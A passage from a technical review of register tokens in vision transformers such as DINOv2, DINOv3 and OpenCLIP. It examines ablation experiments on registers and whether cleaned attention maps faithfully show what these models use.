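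Baxevanakis and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, which matters little for gaps of ten points or more but makes smaller gaps uncertain. In DeiT-III Medium, for example, the position probe predicted the exact position for 7.5% of normal tokens and 7.1% of outliers, but its average error was smaller for the outliers.

They found outliers in small models too, so the problem is more common than the 2023 results for DINOv2 suggested, but not necessarily more harmful. Darcet and colleagues' DeiT-III Base also had outliers. After registers removed them, its ImageNet accuracy was the same, its segmentation score was 0.2 points higher and its depth error was 0.001 higher.

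## Whether models use the image-specific content of registers

Trained registers contain information about the image, but detecting it with a probe doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses it. Two studies that tested this on the model itself seem to disagree. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers of Small and Base models with values unrelated to the image and saw almost no loss in performance. Lappe and Giese found that in the giant DINOv2 model, the information [CLS] collects in the last layer depends more on the registers than on the patches.

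### Overwriting the registers after every block

Parodi and colleagues compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with registers, and DINOv3. They ran the main tests on the Small size, with 12 blocks and 384 coordinates per token, and repeated them on Base. For each image, the procedure was:

1. Run one block.
2. Overwrite the four registers with zeros, their averages for that block, matched noise, or the registers of another image.
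3. Run the next block on the altered sequence, and repeat to the end.
4. Use the final [CLS] token or patch tokens for the test.

Within a block, the other tokens attend to the registers as they were at its start, so resetting the registers between blocks keeps new content from reaching the patches or [CLS]. Block 1 may be a small exception, because the replacement starts after it and Parodi and colleagues seem to count blocks from 0. If so, the other tokens in block 1 still attend to the real registers, though only one block has updated these by then.

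Classification used a linear probe on [CLS], trained on only 40 images per class, which probably explains the low absolute scores. Segmentation on VOC 2012 and correspondence both used patch tokens. The correspondence test matches each patch in one view of a photograph to the most similar patch in another view, and a match is correct if it lies within one patch of the right place. The table gives the results for the Small models with registers, with segmentation in mIoU and the other scores in per cent.

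| Registers | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 | Correspondence, DINOv2 | Correspondence, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 | 69.1 | 78.9 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| Averages | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
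| From other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 68.5 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers greatly lowered scores, especially in DINOv3, but no other replacement changed any score by more than 0.6 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about half a point, so the slightly higher score with registers from other images is probably not a real gain.

The Base models behaved the same way. Zeroing lowered classification accuracy from 74.5% to 55.2% in DINOv2 and from 73.3% to 36.8% in DINOv3. The largest loss from any other replacement was 0.8 points, in DINOv2's correspondence score.

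The 2024 experiment with average registers did not show whether the registers did anything at all. In the Small and Base models they evidently do, because removing their constant part as well as their image-specific part sharply reduces performance. Parodi and colleagues' results also cover patch-level tasks and DINOv3.

The paper doesn't state whether Parodi and colleagues trained a new probe for each replacement or reused the one trained on unmodified features. If they reused it, part of the drop after zeroing may come from a mismatch between the modified features and those the probe was trained on, rather than from lost information. The results for the other replacements are convincing either way, and more so with a reused probe, since it wasn't trained on the modified features.

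### Why zeros do so much damage

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, in language models, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation. Zeroing a register also removes its constant part, which replacing it with an average would preserve. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zeroing can take a model far outside its usual range of activations, and Parodi and colleagues consider this the main reason zeroing does damage.

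They support this by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each replacement changes the attention weights. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

| Divergence in the last layer | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| DINOv3 Small | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.232 | 0.009 |
| DINOv3 Base | 0.183 | 0.002 |

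The divergence was zero in the first block and grew from there, so the disturbance builds up as it passes through the network.

As a control, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patch tokens instead of the registers. Classification performance fell by at most 1.0 point in the Small models and 2.3 points in the Base models. They conclude that register positions are uniquely vulnerable, but the comparison is uneven because registers receive far more attention. In the last layer of DINOv2-small, the four registers receive 17.9% of the attention from [CLS], while four average patches out of 256 together receive at most about 1.3%. Zeroing the four patches with the most attention would be a fairer control.

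However, the control does help explain the damage. DINOv2 adds position information only at the input, so a zeroed patch and a zeroed register have the same key and value in the next block. Both experiments therefore put the same four unusual vectors into the sequence, yet in DINOv2-small zeroing patches lowers accuracy by 1.0 point and zeroing registers lowers it by 18.9. The presence of zero vectors alone can't explain this difference. In the control, the real registers still draw attention as usual, so most of the damage seems to come from losing the constant that they normally supply. This fits the finding that a fixed attention bias restores the accuracy of OpenCLIP without outliers.

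Zeroing registers therefore overstates how much the model depends on their image-specific content, but it correctly shows that the model needs something in their place.

Parodi, in *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, an online account of this work, also describes zeroing the registers one at a time. The four separate losses in classification added up to 5.2 points in DINOv2 and 7.0 in DINOv3, far less than the 18.9 and 36.6 points lost when all four registers were zero. This pattern makes sense if a remaining register can take over as the attention sink. (The account describes zeroing only at the final layer, but by then a register can no longer affect other tokens. The figures must come from zeroing in earlier blocks too.)

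The same account reports that [CLS] in DINOv3 gave 21.1% of its attention to one register, although a probe classified only 3.0% of images correctly from that register and 50.1% from another. So class information isn't what draws attention to the first register. The evidence for DINOv2 is contradictory, because Parodi describes the register with the most attention as unusually poor for classification, while the supplement by Parodi and colleagues describes the same register as having the most class information.

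Parodi and colleagues also report that classification depends on registers only in the last two blocks, although [CLS] already attends to them in the middle of the network. This timing is doubtful because [CLS] contains little class information before those blocks, even with the registers intact. Up to layer 8, probe accuracy was below 6% in DINOv2 with registers and below 14% in DINOv3, so zeroing the registers could not lower it much. Correspondence peaks around layers 6 to 8, so it would be a better test of earlier dependence.

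### Missing content and wrong content

Performance could survive a replacement for two reasons. The patches and [CLS] might take in almost nothing image-specific from the registers, or they might take in something that the tests don't need. To see how much the patches change, Parodi and colleagues compared their final vectors with and without the replacement. When averages replaced the registers, the cosine similarity was 0.999 in DINOv3 and 0.959 in DINOv2. (After zeroing, it was about 0.6 in both.)

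They take these figures as evidence that the replacements change the model's internal state. That is reasonable for DINOv2, where a similarity of 0.959 leaves about 8% of a vector's squared length unexplained. But in DINOv3 the patches hardly changed, which suggests that they take in very little image-specific content from the registers, at least at this size.

Even plausible replacements can be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside a network's natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes with misleading results. Shuffling can create an unnatural sequence, because a register might come from a photograph of a dog in one block and a ship in the next. But it is unlikely that averages, noise and shuffled registers would all hide the same dependence on image-specific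 content.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes between harm from deleting information and harm from spoofing, which gives the rest of the network false information. Replacing registers with average values mostly deletes information, whereas replacing them with registers from another image also supplies false information. If a model used the image-specific content of its registers, substituting another image's registers should therefore do more harm than substituting average values.

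The image decoder built by Drexlin and colleagues does use the image-specific content of registers. Replacing the real registers with averages raised the error in the image's average colour about eightfold, and replacing them with shuffled registers, which were predicted from the patches of other images, raised it about elevenfold. The error in structure and texture was 0.129 with averages and 0.133 with shuffled registers. In Parodi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, shuffled registers did no clear harm.

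Drexlin and colleagues also gave the decoder the original patches with registers from a recoloured copy of the image. The average colour of the decoder's output moved about halfway towards that of the copy. As with a probe, the decoder's use of the colour information doesn't show that the patches or [CLS] inside DINOv2 use it too.

They suggest that registers may be dispensable for classification but not in general. ImageNet categories depend mostly on what an object is, and much less on lighting or blur. A stricter version of Parodi and colleagues' test would predict the colour or lighting of a scene from [CLS] and the patches, with the registers replaced by averages. If the prediction gets worse, the other tokens normally get this information from the registers. Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests on frozen features and leave open whether register content matters for adapting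 a model with few examples or for generating images.

### Whether registers shield patches from [CLS]

Parodi and colleagues also replaced [CLS] with its average, and classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They conclude that [CLS] contains image-specific information, unlike registers, whose exact content the model doesn't need.

But the result follows from the design. The classifier reads only [CLS], so if [CLS] is the same for every image, the classifier must give the same answer for every image. It doesn't read the registers, so the two replacements are not comparable. A better comparison would replace [CLS] in the earlier blocks and leave it unchanged in the last few, or measure the effect on the patches.

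The paper also claims that registers keep the patches from depending on [CLS], based on the following segmentation scores (mIoU) before and after zeroing [CLS] in every block.

| Model | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without registers | 70.8 → 33.7 | 72.0 → 46.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 71.3 → 70.7 | 72.3 → 72.3 |
| DINOv3 | 78.5 → 78.5 | 83.4 → 82.8 |

In the Small models, the loss is 37.1 points without registers and 0.7 with them (before rounding). For correspondence in DINOv2-small, the loss is 15.9 points without registers and 0.8 with them.

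All these figures come from zeroing. Parodi and colleagues report results with a plausible replacement for [CLS] only on classification, so they did not test this claim with the control that changed their conclusions about registers.

The small losses are still convincing, because zeroing tends to exaggerate how much a model depends on a token's content. If zeroing [CLS] barely harms the patches in the models with registers, they can hardly depend on it. The large loss without registers is much harder to interpret. In that model, according to Parodi, [CLS] receives between 20% and 36% of the patches' attention in every layer, so it may serve as the attention sink. Zeroing it would then remove a constant that the patches need. When a model has registers, they can supply that constant instead.

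To test this, one could replace [CLS] with its average across images in DINOv2-small without registers and measure segmentation. A score near 70 would mean that the patches need [CLS] only as a constant. If the score fell to about 34 again, that would mean they depend on its information about the image. Without this test, the figures support the claim that registers make patches robust to losing [CLS], but not that registers replace [CLS] as a source of information.

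Parodi and colleagues also argue that if registers take over global computation, the patches should need fewer dimensions. They measure this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which an image's patch vectors spread. In the last layer of the Small models, the median effective rank was 13.5 for DINOv2 without registers, 8.7 for DINOv2 with registers and 4.0 for DINOv3. But these models were trained separately, and DINOv3 differs in several other ways. At layer 6, DINOv2's effective rank was higher with registers (41.7) than without (32.3). Effective rank also doesn't measure what, if anything, moved from the patches to the registers.

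### Restricting what [CLS] reads in the last layer

Lappe and Giese worked with DINOv2 models with registers in all four sizes, from Small to giant. In the last attention layer, [CLS] gathers information from both kinds of token:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch contribution}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register contribution}}$$

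The Small and Base models gave most of this attention to patches, and the Large and giant models gave more to registers. But in the giant model, [CLS] attended mainly to the patches in some images and almost ignored them in others.

To compare the full output with the output from only one kind of token, Lappe and Giese used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. If each row of X and Y is the output for one image, after subtracting the average over all images, then

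$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two sets of outputs have the same pattern of similarities between images, up to scale. Patches alone came close to 1 only in the Small and Base models. The results were similar on COCO and ImageNet.

For one image, Lappe and Giese also computed the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the full output of the giant model's last attention layer. It was −0.0092, so the two vectors were practically at right angles. They note that the mismatch is not this large for every image.

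These results show that the register contribution matters in the largest models, but it could matter without containing anything that the registers store about the image. Suppose each register has a fixed value v′ in every head. Its contribution to the output of that head is then

$$a_j(\text{image}) \; v'_j$$

The giant model has 24 heads and four registers, so up to 96 such attention weights can vary from image to image. CKA is sensitive to this variation but not to the part of the output that is the same for all images.

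The right angle in the single example doesn't settle whether models use the image-specific content of registers either. If the registers add a fixed vector that is ten times as long as the patch contribution and at right angles to it, the patch contribution has a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 to the total. If the fixed vector instead pointed slightly against the patch contribution, the similarity would fall to zero.

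Lappe and Giese also tested top-five classification accuracy with one training image and one test image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained the classifier on the full output and tested it on the restricted outputs. The poor results with patches alone in the two largest models are hard to interpret. Dropping the register contribution also removes any part of it that is the same for every image, which shifts every test vector away from those the classifier was trained on. Zero-ablation has the same weakness. Replacing the register contribution with its average, or training a separate classifier on the patch contribution, would show how much class information the patches provide.

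### Nearly identical vectors with different content

The giant model's highest-norm register has an average similarity of 0.9989 between images. Lappe and Giese argue that a few very large coordinates dominate this figure, so the register may still contain image-specific content for the model to use.

The earlier example of two tokens that share one massive activation shows how strong this effect can be. If the shared coordinate is 300 and the other 1,023 coordinates are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the cosine similarity is about

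$$\frac{300^2}{300^2 + 1023} \approx 0.99$$

The two tokens have nothing in common except one number. Without that coordinate, their similarity would be close to zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as layer normalisation does, leaves the similarity almost unchanged, because it shrinks all coordinates of a token by the same factor (about 9.4 here). The learned scale can change the similarity, because each coordinate has its own. If the scale is 0.01 for the shared coordinate and 1 for the others, the similarity falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. The layer normalisation before the last attention step shrinks the register's dominant coordinates, and the matrices that produce the keys and values can also give them little or no weight.

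The real figure leaves room for content too. A similarity of 0.9989 means that about 0.11% of the squared length differs between images. This register's norm was about ten times that of the other tokens, so the part that varies could be roughly a third as long as an ordinary token:

$$\sqrt{0.0011 \times 10^2} \approx 0.33$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, had described the same problem in language models. They found that one to three coordinates often dominate cosine similarity but are not the ones that matter most for the model's behaviour. Standardising each coordinate corrects the measure.

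Lappe and Giese's reply therefore refutes the claim that registers can't contain image-specific information, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. In the example, the ordinary coordinates enter the attention step at only about a tenth of their usual size, so the value matrices would have to amplify them for the content to have much influence.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Parodi and colleagues | Lappe and Giese |
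|---|---|---|
| Models with registers | DINOv2 and DINOv3, Small and Base | DINOv2, Small to giant |
| Layers changed | All blocks from block 1 | Last attention layer only |
| Intervention | Replace the registers | Drop the registers or the patches |
| What [CLS] already contained | Included in the output | Left out of the comparison |
| Measure | Performance on tasks | Match with the full attention output, one-shot classification |

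The two groups' results are compatible at the model sizes both tested. Lappe and Giese find that in Small and Base models, [CLS] gets nearly all of its image structure in the last layer from the patches, which helps explain why average registers work well in those models.

For the Large and giant models, the most important difference is probably in the residual path. Lappe and Giese leave out what [CLS] already contains when they compare registers with patches. In a separate analysis of DINOv2 without registers, they found that the giant model's [CLS] is already very close to its final state when it enters the last layer, so the last attention step makes only small corrections. If the same is true with registers, their comparison omits most of what a classifier would use.

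This suggests a way to reconcile the findings, though no experiment has tested it directly. In large models, [CLS] may have gathered most of its information about the image before the last layer, where the registers then contribute mainly a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The register contribution would dominate the last attention step, as Lappe and Giese found, but replacing its content would do little harm. The 2024 result with average registers fits this, since it also held for the giant model. The results of Marouani and colleagues fit too, since their DINOv2 Large did about as well with fixed attention biases as with registers, and fixed biases can't store anything about an image.

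It is also possible that large models do read image-specific content from their registers but have the same information elsewhere. The replacement would then preserve ImageNet accuracy but might impair finer distinctions. Neither Parodi and colleagues nor the 2024 experiment tested classification of aircraft variants or bird species, where the storage view predicts the greatest damage.

An experiment on the giant DINOv2 with registers could decide between these explanations by separating how much [CLS] attends to the registers from what it receives from them:

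1. Record the attention weights from [CLS] in the last layer of the unmodified model.
2. Keep these weights for each image, but replace the registers' values with their averages over many images.
3. Repeat this with the values from another image's registers.
4. Compare each output with the full one using CKA, both with and without what [CLS] already contained.
5. Replace the registers after every block in the same model, and classify aircraft variants and bird species from [CLS] alone.

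If average values preserve the match with the full output in step 4, the variation that Lappe and Giese measured comes from the attention weights rather than from what the registers store. If average values weaken the match, and registers from other images weaken it further, [CLS] reads image-specific content in the last layer. The final step would show whether any task depends on that content, including content that other tokens might have read from the registers in earlier layers.

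Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, has already distinguished information that a related model stores from information it uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), copying the token of an extra object into an image with one object changed a counting model's answer from 1 to 2, but only when done in the early layers. Varma and colleagues plan to use this method on registers and outliers, along with matched ablations at layers 4, 8 and 11 of DINOv2. They plan to test the Small, Base and Large models but not the giant one, where Lappe and Giese found the strongest dependence on registers.

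## Whether smoother attention maps show what the model uses

Darcet et al. and Jiang et al. both describe the cleaner attention maps of models with registers as more interpretable. This could mean that the bright areas match the objects in the picture, or that they show which parts of the picture determined the model's output. Most of the evidence is only about whether the bright areas match the objects.

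### How an attention map is made

The usual map comes from the last attention layer:

1. In each head, take the attention weights from [CLS] to every patch.
2. Average them over the heads.
3. Leave out the weights for [CLS] itself and for any registers.
4. Arrange the rest in the patch grid, enlarge it to the size of the image, and colour it so that the largest weight is brightest.

Swin and PVT have no [CLS], so Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged the attention that each patch receives from all tokens.

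In an image of 256 patches, the average patch can receive at most 0.4% of the attention. If one outlier takes 30%, it appears about 110 times as bright as the average of the others, and the object is barely visible in the attention map. The bright spot is still accurate, because [CLS] does attend to that patch.

Much of this attention moves to the registers, but step 3 hides it and step 4 rescales the remaining attention to fill the full colour range. Lappe and Giese found that the registers in the Large and giant DINOv2 models receive more of the attention than the patches do, so a clean map of these models shows the smaller part of it.

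### How researchers judge smoothness

Much of the evidence for smoother maps is visual. Darcet and colleagues, for example, concluded that one register removes the specks after looking at sample maps. They support this with the distribution of token norms, which is objective but indirect evidence, since a token in DINOv2 Large can dominate the map without an unusual output norm. Better object discovery is also indirect evidence, because LOST uses patch features rather than the map.

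*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) averages the attention maps of all ImageNet validation images, which avoids choosing examples. However, averaging would blur together specks that appear in a different place in each image.

They also measured how widely attention spreads, using normalised entropy. If p_i is patch i's share of the attention and N the number of patches, this is

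$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The normalized entropy of an attention map equals 1 when attention is perfectly even and 0 when one patch gets all of it. But it can't distinguish attention on an object from a spike on a single background patch. Attention spread evenly over an object that covers 77 of 256 patches gives an entropy of 0.78, and so does a map in which one background patch gets a third of the attention and the other patches share the rest equally.

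### Using the map as a segmentation mask

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduced a test that compares maps with hand-drawn object outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photographs from 445 categories. Every pixel brighter than the map's average counts as object, and the rest as background. The test scores the resulting mask by mean intersection over union (mIoU) and by pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label. A third score, mean average precision (mAP), needs no threshold and is high when object pixels rank above background pixels.

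Jiang and colleagues ran a version of this test on DINOv2 Large and OpenCLIP. Nozawa and colleagues tested the same public DINOv2 models on the same photographs, and also tested Large models they had trained on ImageNet.

| Study | Model | mIoU | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Public DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Public DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
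| Jiang and colleagues | Public DINOv2, test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| Nozawa and colleagues | Public DINOv2 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Nozawa and colleagues | Public DINOv2, trained registers | 53.7 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Nozawa and colleagues | Own DINOv2 | 51.9 | 72.0 | 81.2 |
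| Nozawa and colleagues | Own DINOv2, trained registers | 63.7 | 80.7 | 85.4 |

In Jiang and colleagues' results, trained registers lower DINOv2's mIoU and raise its pixel accuracy, while the test-time register raises OpenCLIP's mIoU and lowers its pixel accuracy. A change in mask size can explain both results, because when most of the image is background, a smaller mask can have higher accuracy but lower IoU. If an object fills 10 of 100 patches, a mask that marks 8 of them plus 8 background patches has an accuracy of 90% and an IoU of 8/18, or 44%. A mask that marks only 4 object patches and no background has an accuracy of 94% but an IoU of 40%.

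Outliers can shrink the mask by raising the map's average, which the original test uses as the threshold. Suppose 76 object patches each have a weight of 2 and 180 background patches each have a weight of 1. The average is 1.3, so the mask covers exactly the object. If one background patch becomes an outlier with a weight of 200, the average rises to 2.07, and the mask contains only the outlier. The average precision would still be about 95%, since only one background patch ranks above the object. Removing outliers can therefore change mIoU a lot even if the rest of the map doesn't improve.

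Nozawa and colleagues found a higher mIoU and a lower accuracy with trained registers in the public DINOv2, while Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Nozawa and colleagues set the threshold at the average, and if Jiang and colleagues used a different threshold, that could explain the opposite results.

The two mIoU scores probably don't measure the same thing either. An mIoU averaged over object and background can't be lower than half the pixel accuracy, because each class's overlap is at least as large as the share of the image correctly labelled as that class, and these two shares add up to the accuracy. For the public DINOv2, half the pixel accuracy of 87.6 is 43.8, but Jiang and colleagues report an mIoU of 38.3, so they presumably counted only the object.

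The mAP scores are easier to compare. Trained registers lowered mAP slightly in both studies, but the test-time register raised it by 0.5 points for DINOv2 and 2.9 for OpenCLIP. Jiang and colleagues suspect that OpenCLIP gained more because its maps had more artifacts.

Trained registers helped much more in the models that Nozawa and colleagues trained themselves, where all three scores improved and mIoU rose by almost 12 points. They did only one training run of each kind, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the registers. But registers can evidently help more than they do in the public models.

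A visible artifact also doesn't necessarily lower the scores. Nozawa and colleagues trained another model with registers and an additional loss that encourages attention outside a chosen box. Its average attention map had a bright spot in the top left corner, but its mIoU was 63.65, compared with 63.67 without the extra loss. When they combined this loss with one that encourages attention inside the box, the maps matched objects better (mIoU rose to 67.3), but the model got slightly worse at recognising them (classification with a linear probe fell from 82.6% to 81.8%).

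### A language model's attention to the image

Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B but did not pass it to the language model, which takes the encoder's image tokens and the question as input. They then averaged the language model's attention from the answer token to the image tokens over all layers and heads.

The encoder's outliers also appeared as specks in the language model's attention. Adding the register removed the specks, and the attention followed the relevant parts of the picture more closely. In one example, a question referred to the man closest to the camera, and the clean map showed the attention on the wrong place. The evidence is a set of example images, with no score for how well the maps match the right regions.

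The average benchmark score did not change. The largest drop was 0.5 points, on questions about diagrams and on a general test, and the largest gain was 0.8 points, on a hallucination test. The language model therefore didn't need the outliers it had been attending to, even though they may have contained information about the whole image. The specks in the original attention map did not reliably show what the answers depended on.

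The clean map may not be a good guide to what the model uses. The unchanged scores show that the attention on the outliers was unnecessary, but nobody tested whether the newly visible regions mattered. In the example with the man, one could test this by covering the region that the map highlights and checking whether the answer changes.

### Matching the object and determining the output

*CAMAL* (Hundal, 2026) distinguishes attention alignment, which is how well a model's attention matches the correct image regions, from attention faithfulness, which is how much that attention influences the model's decision. The segmentation test measures only alignment.

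*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured such properties separately for 13 methods of explaining image classifiers. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, gave stable maps that located objects poorly. Some other methods scored very well when the target was a box around the object, but tests with exact outlines showed that these scores were mostly due to the lenient metric. A map can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another, even among measures that don't test whether it is faithful.

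A well-aligned attention map can still be unfaithful to what the model uses, for several reasons. A patch contributes its attention weight times its value vector, so a patch with 30% of the attention and a value vector a tenth of the usual length adds no more than an ordinary patch with 3%. OpenCLIP's value layers suppress outliers in much the same way. The map also omits the information [CLS] carries from earlier layers and receives from registers. Lappe and Giese found that in the giant DINOv2, the output from patches alone can differ greatly from the full output, and they advise against relying on that model's attention maps.

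Jiang and colleagues moved CLIP's outliers onto misleading text in images, and the text then rarely misled the model. Outliers attract attention wherever they are, so the edited model's attention map should be brightest on the text, even though the model no longer uses what those patches show.

### Decoding single patches

Another way to make a map is to feed each patch token to the model's own classifier as if it were [CLS] and measure how strongly the token indicates the correct class. Unlike a linear probe, this patch decoding requires no new training. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) applied it to dozens of models, using photographs with object outlines from the PartImageNet++ dataset.

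For each image, they averaged the class score over the object patches and over the background patches. They then calculated the share of images in which the object's average was higher. They call a model aligned if this share is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable in between.

| DINOv2 size | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
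| Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |

DINOv2 Large is unexplainable with or without registers, although both versions classify more than 92% of these photographs correctly. With registers, the object scored higher than the background in fewer than half of the images. The same model's attention map separates objects from background reasonably well, with an mAP of about 80. So [CLS] attends to the object, but the object's tokens don't resemble the correct class more than the background tokens do.

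Because DINOv2's classifier also takes the patch average as input, Schaffer and colleagues replaced only the [CLS] part of the input with the patch token. To check that this didn't distort the result, they trained new classifiers on [CLS] alone. The Large model's scores were similar to those in the first test, with 65.0% without registers and 39.2% with them.

Schaffer and colleagues conclude that registers don't determine whether patch decoding works. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that registers make no difference. The score fell by 22 points in the Large model and rose by 21 in the giant one. Because Meta trained the versions separately, something other than registers could have caused either change.

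Every CLIP-style model they tested was inverted. In the public OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 models trained on two billion images, the object scored higher in fewer than 4% of the photographs, consistent with the low Patch Scores Shi and colleagues found on objects. Yet OpenCLIP's attention maps rank object pixels above background fairly well, and a test-time register improves them. Two maps of the same kind of model can highlight opposite parts of the picture, so at least one can't be a simple guide to what the model uses.

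Schaffer and colleagues also prove that good performance doesn't guarantee a sensible map. They construct a small transformer that classifies a simple kind of image optimally, and they can change a number α in its value matrix without changing any output. In essence, if e_n is the evidence for a class at patch n and E the total over all patches, [CLS] always receives a score of log E, while a patch receives

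$$\log\left(E + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose E is 10, with 8 from the object and 0.5 from one background patch. For α = 1, the sums inside the logarithm are 18 for the object and 10.5 for the background patch, so the map highlights the object. For α = −1, the sums are 2 and 9.5, so the map is inverted. For a very large α, both sums are close to 10, so the map is blank.

The three versions give identical answers for every image and rely on the object equally. This result applies to patch decoding, not attention maps, and the toy model has only one attention layer. But it shows that, at least for this method, a map can change completely while what determines the output stays the same.

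### Masking the tokens that receive attention

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the parts that a map marks as important and see whether the output changes. Chefer and colleagues did this with a supervised ViT-B, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaging the accuracy over this range. The average was 24.0% when they removed the pixels with the most attention first and 45.6% when they removed those with the least first. Attention therefore helped identify the pixels that mattered, but their own method, which also uses gradients, separated the two cases better (17.0% and 54.2%).

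Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, masked tokens inside the network instead. Using 5,000 ImageNet images, they ranked the patches separately in each attention head and masked more and more of them, starting with the highest-ranked. The DINOv2 models were the Small, Base and Large versions with registers.

Besides attention from [CLS], they tested a ranking that they call TokenRank. It treats the attention matrix A as the probabilities of moving from one token to another and finds the share of time π that a long random walk would spend at each token:

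$$\pi^\top A = \pi^\top$$

A token ranks highly if it receives attention from tokens that also receive a lot of attention. The table gives the average accuracy during masking as a fraction of the original accuracy, so a lower number means the highly ranked tokens were more important.

| Ranking | Supervised ViT | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
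| Attention from [CLS] | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Attention of the centre patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Attention from [CLS] is much better than chance at finding patches that matter. But it never beats attention from the centre patch, and in CLIP and DINO it does clearly worse.

Erel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise ten ImageNet classes from the attention maps alone. For DINOv2, it reached 95.1% accuracy with attention from [CLS] and 79.0% with attention from the centre patch. The [CLS] maps therefore contain much more information about what is in the picture, but they are no better at identifying the patches that the model needs.

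Masking can also do damage by removing attention sinks, regardless of what information they contain. This is a serious concern for CLIP and the supervised models, where sinks form on patches. It is less of a concern for DINOv2, because Erel and colleagues excluded [CLS] and the registers after finding that masking them caused a massive drop in accuracy. An ordinary attention map therefore omits the tokens the model needs most.

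The masking test doesn't settle whether cleaning a map makes it more faithful. It doesn't include a DINOv2 model without registers, and it masks tokens only in the first half of the layers, whereas attention maps usually come from the last layer. A better test would use one DINOv2 Large to make two maps of each image, one before and one after adding a test-time register. It would then remove the same share of pixels according to each map and measure the unedited model's accuracy. If the clean map is more faithful, removing its brightest areas should lower accuracy more. Removing random patches or a fixed central area would provide useful baselines.

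### Uses of a cleaned map

A cleaned map is useful for finding the main object without labels, for example to crop a photograph. Among the public DINOv2 models with registers, Large and giant classify images more accurately than Base but are worse at finding the main object. Nozawa and colleagues measured an mIoU of 65.6 for Base, 53.7 for Large and 55.6 for giant. The map is also a quick way to check whether an edit has moved the attention sinks off the patches.

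An attention map can suggest which part of the image caused a model's mistake, but confirming this takes an intervention, such as covering that part. A bright area is weak evidence that the model uses that part of the image, and a dark area is even weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner. Information about the watermark could reach [CLS] or a register in an early layer, and the last layer's map might then show a clean outline of the horse and nothing in the corner. Anyone checking the classifier with that map would miss the problem, but removing the watermark from the photographs would reveal it.
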